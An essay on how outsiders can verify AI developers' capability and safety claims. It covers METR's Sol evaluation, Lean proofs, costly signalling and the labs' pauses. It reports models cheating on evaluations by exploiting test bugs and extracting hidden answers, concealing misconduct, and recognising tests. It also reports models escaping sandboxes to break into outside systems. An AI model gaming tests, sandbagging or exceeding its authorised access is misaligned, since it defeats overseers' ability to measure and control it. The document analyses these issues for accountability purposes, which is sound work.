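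*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. Stanford HAI observes that companies often test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim something broad, such as an ability to reason. A developer can answer the guide's three questions in advance by stating seven things.

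### The parts of a checkable claim

A developer should first state the exact version of the model it tested, because a result for one version may not hold for another. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version. A model with fewer restrictions may help with requests that the public version refuses, so readers need to know which version produced a score.

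The developer should then state the name of the test, the number of tasks, and the scoring rule, including what counted as success. It should also describe the elicitation, meaning the tools and instructions the model had and the number of attempts it was given. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

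The threshold is the score at which the developer would call the model dangerous, or better than its predecessor. The developer should set it before running the test, since a company that has already seen the score can choose a threshold that gives the result it wants. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the score, which matters most when the test has few tasks. A model that passes 10 of 20 tasks scores 50%, but its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

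Readers also need to know which result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If the developer ran ten tests with a threshold for each, it should say whether crossing one threshold would have been enough. It should also list what it left out and why, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a missing result was bad, secret or never obtained. For a risk claim, it should add the risk that remains after its safeguards. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) includes this item in its proposed checklist for auditing release documents.

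A claim OpenAI published in September 2026 lacks most of these parts. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a mathematical proof and credited it to an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", the company's flagship. The right-hand column below restates that comparison in checkable form, with fictitious details and figures.

| Part | What OpenAI published about the comparison | A checkable version |
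|---|---|---|
| Model version | "An internal model", still in training | The version saved on 4 September 2026, compared with the GPT-6 Astra that customers use |
| Test and scoring rule | "Our benchmarks, including mathematics" | 200 unsolved problems chosen by outside mathematicians; a solution counts if a computer verifies a proof of a statement they approved beforehand |
| Elicitation | Nothing | The same tools for both models, five attempts per problem and $1,000 of computing per attempt |
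| Threshold | Nothing | Recorded on 1 September: "significantly" means that even the low end of the margin of error exceeds 5 percentage points |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | New model 41%, Astra 22%; a lead of 19 points, with a 95% margin of 10 to 28 |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | A low end of 5 points or less, after which OpenAI would have dropped the word "significantly" |
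| What was left out | Nothing | Eight problems that turned out to have published solutions; a coding comparison that ended level |

The checkable version is longer and also narrower, because it supports a lead only in research mathematics, not in general capability. Outsiders could still check only half of it, because they could rerun Astra on the 200 problems but would have to trust the score OpenAI reports for a model they cannot use.

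### How many published claims pass

Few published claims come close to this standard. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information the developer had released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility and found 21% of them, or about 13, directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what a checker would need. Developers could fix the first two by writing more carefully, but fixing the third requires them to provide that access.

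Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and it is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the actual share of checkable claims could plausibly lie between 13% and 33%, and four claims from the same document are likely to share the same faults. Another auditor using a different rubric might also classify some claims differently. The audit measured whether people could check the claims, so the 79% that failed may well be true.

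Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit with a looser standard, found a similar problem. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Many models on Hugging Face are far from the frontier, so these figures are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. But weaker support for safety claims is unsurprising, since a developer can support a capability claim with a score but needs a further argument to show that the score implies safety.

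### From a score to a conclusion about safety

In 2025 critics complained that developers were leaving this argument out. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all cited tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that their models were safe enough to release. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test to have little room left to measure improvement, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't say what score would have shown that they could.

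The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what they meant. For one group of hacking tests, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model.

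The companies can reasonably argue that the tests are much easier than the real thing. A test task may take an hour and fit easily into the model's working memory, while building a weapon or breaking into a company takes weeks of work in which many things go wrong. A model could therefore outscore experts on every question and still be of little use to a terrorist. But a developer that believes this needs to say so and specify which harder test would change its mind, because otherwise no score could count as a warning.

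By 2026 Anthropic, at least, was publishing more of its argument. It released a technical report and an updated risk assessment when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and two British bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS, published their own evaluations. Anthropic also ran one test on a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents so that the test could be repeated under the same conditions. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, nevertheless cites the release as an example of safety claims that depend on results outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on internal methods.

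After reading eight release documents and policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, Samadi similarly concluded in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the evidence that matters most to a release decision can remain inside the company. The 2026 documents therefore address only part of the criticism. Readers can dispute a written argument without seeing the data behind it, which is better than having no argument to dispute, but they cannot tell whether the redacted passages would support it.

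### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating success to length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

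Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

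| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill it didn't show, although finding the exploit took skill of another kind. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR missed would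 have counted as success under all three rules and inflated every figure.

METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that Sol fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR said it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers can at least see what the conclusion is based on, though they cannot check the scores.

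OpenAI could have misled its audience by truthfully quoting any of these results. It could have told investors that an independent evaluator had measured a time horizon of more than 270 hours, without mentioning that this counted cheating as success. It could have told regulators that the same evaluator's standard method gave 11.3 hours, without mentioning the upper limit of 40 hours or that METR distrusted the figure. Or it could have reported only that METR had found no Critical capability, which would have concealed the cheating. METR prevented this by publishing all three figures, with the rule behind each, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review beforehand.

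### Claims that carry their own proof

Outsiders can check some claims without trusting the developer or the tester. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and anyone who downloads the file can run the check. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they stood to gain.

The most prominent example was OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in finite time, and in September 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that it could. According to The Next Web, OpenAI first described the result on a press call without having published the proof. Two competitors, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had meanwhile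 released work on related problems with Lean files that anyone could check.

OpenAI then published a 166-page manuscript and its own Lean code. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that several mathematicians called the manuscript virtually unreadable. But the code compiled, meaning the computer accepted the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the community seemed to agree on that basis that the result was correct. Even mathematicians who distrusted OpenAI's conduct could therefore accept its theorem within weeks.

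Even after the computer accepts a proof in Lean, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. The computer's check also does not cover the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's code with its manuscript and found that they did not match. For one estimate, the manuscript requires four extra derivatives of a function while the code requires five, because the two use different arguments.

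In a simpler demonstration, Bastounis and his colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof, which compiled but did not confirm the original argument. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's manuscript contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

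Lean also cannot show whether a result is new, because that depends on what other people have written. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from Astra and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That statement was false, and no computer had checked it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts traced key ideas in two of the most exciting results to papers from 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, who co-wrote one of those papers, accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his work. OpenAI changed the announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

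The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes was harder to settle. Both teams had built on methods developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI had known far more about their work than it disclosed. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders, without access to OpenAI's records, could not rule this out either. Lean alone cannot settle scientific credit, as the mathematician Olga Holtz remarked in a post quoted by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science.

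The proof is stronger evidence for the result about fluids than for what OpenAI's model can do. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours, at a computing cost that NPR put at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI's staff chose the versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a success on an easier problem, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. Checking every line of the proof doesn't show how much the staff contributed, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have produced the proof with the same help and budget.

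OpenAI's later releases were harder to check. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the claim is true.

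### How an honest developer can be wrong

A developer can state all seven parts without hiding anything and still be wrong, because its tests may not have brought out what the model can do. In 2025 Anthropic ran two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and its predecessor, known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had earlier measured a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Google DeepMind raised one of its own results from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

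Good elicitation takes skilled staff and time, and a company in a hurry to release has little commercial reason to use them to make its model look more dangerous. Users will keep experimenting after the release, with better tools than the testers had. A developer can help readers allow for capabilities the testers missed by reporting how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers should treat it as a minimum.

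More effort won't solve the problem if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. It might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Suppose a test would otherwise catch 90% of dangerous models, but half of all dangerous models recognise it and behave well. The test then catches only 45%, and a clean result is about as weak as one from a test that misses half of them by accident.

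Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had found and reported cases of the model cheating and concealing misconduct, which suggested to METR that the company would also have noticed something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible but awkward, because a developer could use it to present bad behaviour as reassuring, and would naturally say the same of good behaviour.

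METR thinks conventional testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring. Evidence from outside the tests can help to answer that question. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring its staff's use of the model, which had brought incidents to light. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach it to conceal its intentions.

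### Remedies for selective reporting

Accurate results can also mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

A good test can lose most of its value as evidence when the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs six tests with independent errors, each of which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, and publishes one negative result. A dangerous model would produce at least one negative 47% of the time, and a harmless model almost always would. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should therefore lower that estimate only to about 10%, compared with 3% if the developer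 had run a single test. If the developer had twenty tests to choose from, the estimate should fall only to 18%. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't make this correction.

A list of tests published in advance would show how many tests an AI developer planned to run. Researchers in many fields already do something similar, called preregistration. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, filed a time-stamped plan before it was posted and listed its departures from that plan. An AI developer could publish descriptions of its tests, scoring rules and thresholds before a model finishes training. If the model did something unexpected, the developer would need to add tests, but it could label them as additions. It could keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models on published questions and some questions are dangerous.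 In their place, it could publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that would later prove it had not changed the questions.

The developer should also report every test it ran, including the failures. OpenAI did this only in part with its October manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, which it grouped into 372 families. Readers therefore know that the results are a selection, but they can't work out a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results along with the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too, as Infobae reports. Such a list would show what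 kinds of problem the model cannot yet solve.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but withheld the prompts and the model's name.

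Fixed reporting dates would deal with selective timing. A developer that chooses its own date can wait for a good result or rush one out to keep up with a competitor. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his results. Later that month it said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which until October. Such delays matter because people may form an opinion before anyone asks for evidence. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined threads in two Reddit communities. In one community, among threads where evidence or a request for it ever appeared, it did so within an hour in 27% of the most popular threads and 72% of the others.

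Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their earnings every quarter, whether the quarter was good or bad, and a missing report causes alarm. AI developers could publish test results the same way. The scheduled dates should be deadlines, because a developer that discovers a serious danger in January shouldn't wait until March to report it.

All three remedies depend on the developer's lists being complete. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with laws that make developers disclose their training data. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a developer used the data it disclosed, but they can rarely confirm that it used nothing else. Similarly, they may be able to repeat a test that a developer reports, but they can't see one that it ran and never mentioned. Somebody would have to compare the published list with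 the company's internal records to find the missing test.

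## Actions that cost the developer something

Outsiders who cannot search a developer's records can still see what it gives up. A company loses money when it delays a product or stops a training run, and people tend to believe a warning more readily when the speaker has paid for it. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when such trust is justified, using the example of a job applicant's education. In his model, an employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that studying is so much harder for less able people that the better job isn't worth the effort to them.

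### When a sacrifice is evidence

Under Spence's condition, an action supports a claim only if it would cost the speaker more than it brings in when the claim is false, and less when the claim is true. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) stresses the cost of faking, because a listener learns nothing from a signal that a liar would also be willing to send. The size of the sacrifice doesn't matter by itself. If withholding a model cost every developer $1 billion and brought every developer $2 billion of attention, they would all withhold, whether or not their claims were true.

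Suppose only the developer knows whether its new model is dangerous. Withholding the model would lose $100 million in revenue but bring publicity worth $70 million. Releasing a dangerous model would lead to lawsuits and fines with an expected cost of $60 million. The developer of a dangerous model therefore gives up only $40 million on balance by withholding it, and the publicity more than covers that, so it withholds the model. The developer of a harmless model would give up the full $100 million, which the publicity doesn't cover, so it releases the model. Outsiders can therefore conclude that a withheld model is dangerous.

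| Case | Net cost of withholding a dangerous model | Net cost of withholding a harmless model | Publicity | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 100 | 70 | Only the developer of a dangerous model |
| Publicity is worth more | 40 | 100 | 120 | Both |
| Lost revenue is only 50 | −10 | 50 | 70 | Both |
| Expected liability is only 20 | 80 | 100 | 70 | Neither |

When both developers withhold the model, outsiders learn nothing from the withholding. Critics who call warnings a sales pitch are in effect claiming that publicity is worth 120. Lost revenue might be as low as 50 if computing power is short, because a company that could serve few customers anyway loses little by withholding the model.

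With lost revenue at 100 and liability at 60, withholding is informative as long as the publicity is worth between 40 and 100. The width of that range is the expected liability. If a developer suffered nothing from releasing a dangerous model, the range would vanish and no amount of publicity would separate the two developers. (Liability here includes anything the developer would suffer after a disaster, such as losing its customers.)

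The value of publicity may also depend on whether people believe the warning, which limits bluffing. Suppose publicity is worth 120 when listeners are certain that the model is dangerous, and falls in proportion to their belief. Listeners initially think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If every developer withheld, their estimate would stay at 20% and the publicity would be worth only 24, so bluffing wouldn't pay. In one equilibrium, every developer of a dangerous model withholds, along with 5% of those with harmless ones, and listeners who see a model withheld raise their estimate to 83%. Sceptical listeners therefore make the signal more reliable, but they do little to deter a company that profits from headlines whether or not anyone believes them.

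Listeners don't know exactly how much a developer gains or loses by withholding a model. A listener might see a 75% chance that withholding benefits the developer only if the model is dangerous, and a 25% chance that it benefits the developer either way. Withholding would then be four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so a listener who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to 50%. Even a perfect signal reveals only what the developer believes, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that GPT-2 was dangerous and been wrong.

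### Four ways to pay

Political scientists have adapted Spence's idea to governments that want to make threats and promises credible. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes four kinds of cost, which differ in when the speaker incurs them and whether its later conduct changes the amount. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief, applies these four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of its later conduct | AI example from CSET |
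|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building large facilities for testing |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Continuing verification; accounting for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible cost | Now | It can recover some of the money | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

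CSET also lists licensing requirements as a sunk cost. A government may reveal something about itself by imposing them, but a developer reveals little by obtaining a compulsory licence, since a reckless competitor would need one too.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It considers sunk costs a poor method because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from seeming harmless until it was strong enough to attack, and so would accept the costs at least as willingly. Similarly, a developer that plans to cut corners later also profits from a reputation for care, and a testing facility costs it no more than it costs an honest developer. Installment costs have the same weakness.

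Tying hands works better in principle because it penalizes only a developer that breaks its word. But the penalty has to exceed what the developer would gain by doing so, and Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be enough when the prize is overwhelming power. They are more optimistic about reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow and forfeiting them if the promise is broken. An AI developer could deposit money on similar terms.

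Experiments partly support the theory. Quek found that all four kinds of cost can make a speaker more credible when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), found that participants assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that the people they hoped to impress did not back down as expected. AI companies' costly signals may also fail to persuade. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may assess costs differently from governments, so an official may misjudge how much a month's delay matters to a developer.

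### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until late August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model and had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model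 specifically over such ability.

OpenAI gave up several weeks of progress on some of its most valuable work and, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), also moved resources to safety. This was visible mainly to its own staff. Outsiders know that Astra came out on 3 September, but not when it would have come out without the slowdown.

A careless developer would have had reasons to pause too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and continuing on the same insecure systems risked a second break-in. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but argued that more researchers would have left without it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports his view and lists several senior safety staff who had recently left. Keeping the remaining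 researchers helps a company preparing to sell shares, whether or not Astra is dangerous.

Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Anthropic may have had better safeguards than OpenAI or been less willing to stop, and the two announcements don't show which. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and co-author of the CSET brief, welcomed OpenAI's pause. But she argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, which could be less than OpenAI's two weeks or far more.

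OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days without either. Most of this loss was again invisible to outsiders.

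This pause did produce some evidence that outsiders could check. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems. The models found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. The record is good evidence that OpenAI did real security work, although finding the flaw also advertised its models' skill. In a separate review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and they said they had not verified the company's repairs.

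OpenAI gave up time and sales when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Customers knew that the model was not released but had no access to the test results. The real reason may have been that the model improved too little on GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and a company might rather blame safety than admit that a product was disappointing.

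Still, a developer gains little publicity by reporting that its model is dishonest. Calling a model too powerful to release makes it sound impressive, but few customers want a model that deceives them. The developer of a sound model would therefore be unlikely to imitate this cancellation, which makes it better evidence of a real problem than the August pause.

Listeners should also judge a company that announces a pause by its other actions. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI couldn't end a legally required audit whenever it liked, as it can with a voluntary pause.

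### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It continued the rest of its training. Outsiders couldn't see which environments it had stopped or how much it needed them, and it had the same motive as OpenAI to fix its security before another break-in.

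Anthropic's next delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is harder to dismiss. The company moved the pretraining of its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

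The six-week delay is a sunk cost, while the 14-day wait is an installment cost that Anthropic will incur again with each new model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He published the essay 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors had new reason to object to delays. Outsiders mostly have to take his word for the delay, but a false statement now carries more legal risk because it could mislead public shareholders.

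Less flattering explanations are also possible. Anthropic is installing new computing systems to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the training run might have had to wait anyway. Gangwar notes that Anthropic wants other companies to slow down as well, and a delay puts it at less of a disadvantage if they do. It is also unclear what the pause in general releases covers, since Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones.

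Transferring staff to alignment research is probably the most persuasive part. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking beyond formal commitments to the "natural" signals that organisations produce in the course of their work. An engineer studying alignment isn't making the next model more capable, and a developer would find it hard to fake the reassignment of a hundred engineers, because employees talk and change jobs.

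Anthropic could have made a delay more convincing by letting others see the evidence behind it. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* imagined the company finding that its newest models were dangerously misaligned. In this scenario, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR review the findings, Anthropic presents them to its competitors, and Amodei then asks Congress to make every company pause.

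### The pause pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic once had a policy that went further than any of these delays. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards each capability level would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. CSET would call this commitment tying hands. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, which left it free to continue development but hurt its reputation for keeping its word. Anyone could see the change by comparing the published texts.

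Anthropic (2026) gave innocent reasons for replacing the pledge with goals it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

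Self-interest could also explain why Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pledge to pause requires almost no sacrifice while the threshold is far away, so a company can benefit for years from the trust it brings and drop it when keeping it becomes a burden.

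A pledge that a developer can rewrite can still be credible if the developer would lose more by rewriting it than it gains by making it. Suppose a developer gains trust worth 20 by making a pledge, would lose 100 by pausing, and would lose 10 in reputation by rewriting the pledge. A developer that means to keep its word will make the pledge, but so will one that means to rewrite it, because it comes out 10 ahead. The pledge therefore fails Spence's test, since both kinds of developer make it. If the loss from rewriting were 25, the insincere developer would not pledge.

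Even then, a sincere developer might not keep its pledge. Patell and Guest point out that its leaders and their aims can change. New leaders who cared only about money would rather pay 25 to rewrite the pledge than 100 to pause. The penalty would have to exceed 100 to hold them to it.

Somebody has to impose the penalty for breaking a safety promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which competitors or an outside institution can punish developers that promise to be safe and then aren't, but developers that never promised go unpunished. A company that withdraws its promise before breaking it can claim that it should be treated like those that never promised, and so might escape punishment.

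In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated the change, responds to the charge of bad faith. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His defence makes the change look less like a broken promise, but it also implies that the pledge was weaker than many people thought.

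Some people dispute that the escape clause was clear. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as excluding cases where other developers continued. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust and says that Anthropic abandoned many previous commitments.

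Defenders of written pledges can reply that publicly rewriting one also reveals information. Suppose a developer that expects to reach its pause threshold soon has a 60% chance of rewriting its pledge, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so an observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the developer was nearing its threshold should raise that to 43% after seeing the revision. Anthropic confirmed part of this inference when it wrote that in some cases its models had "clearly approached" the policy's thresholds and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A developer that had never made a pledge could have passed the same point without telling anyone.

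The reply is right, but it is weaker when developers revise their policies often. Anthropic had updated its policy again by 26 May, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. If a developer far from its threshold has a 50% chance of revising its pledge anyway, a revision should raise the 20% belief only to 23%.

A public revision also comes too late to help anyone who relied on the pledge. A developer could fix this by promising to announce any weakening of its policy six months before it takes effect. Regulators and customers would then have time to respond while the old promise still applied. To commit itself to the notice period, the developer could put money in escrow and forfeit it if it shortened the period.

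## Review by outsiders with inside access

Escrow and notice periods can discourage a developer from breaking a promise, but someone still has to check whether it did. Readers can't tell from outside whether a training run stopped or whether a list of tests is complete. Publicly traded companies address the same problem with their accounts by letting an outside accountant read the ledgers and publish an opinion. AI developers have begun to do something similar with third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company that test its models or review its claims. An embedded evaluator does this work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff.

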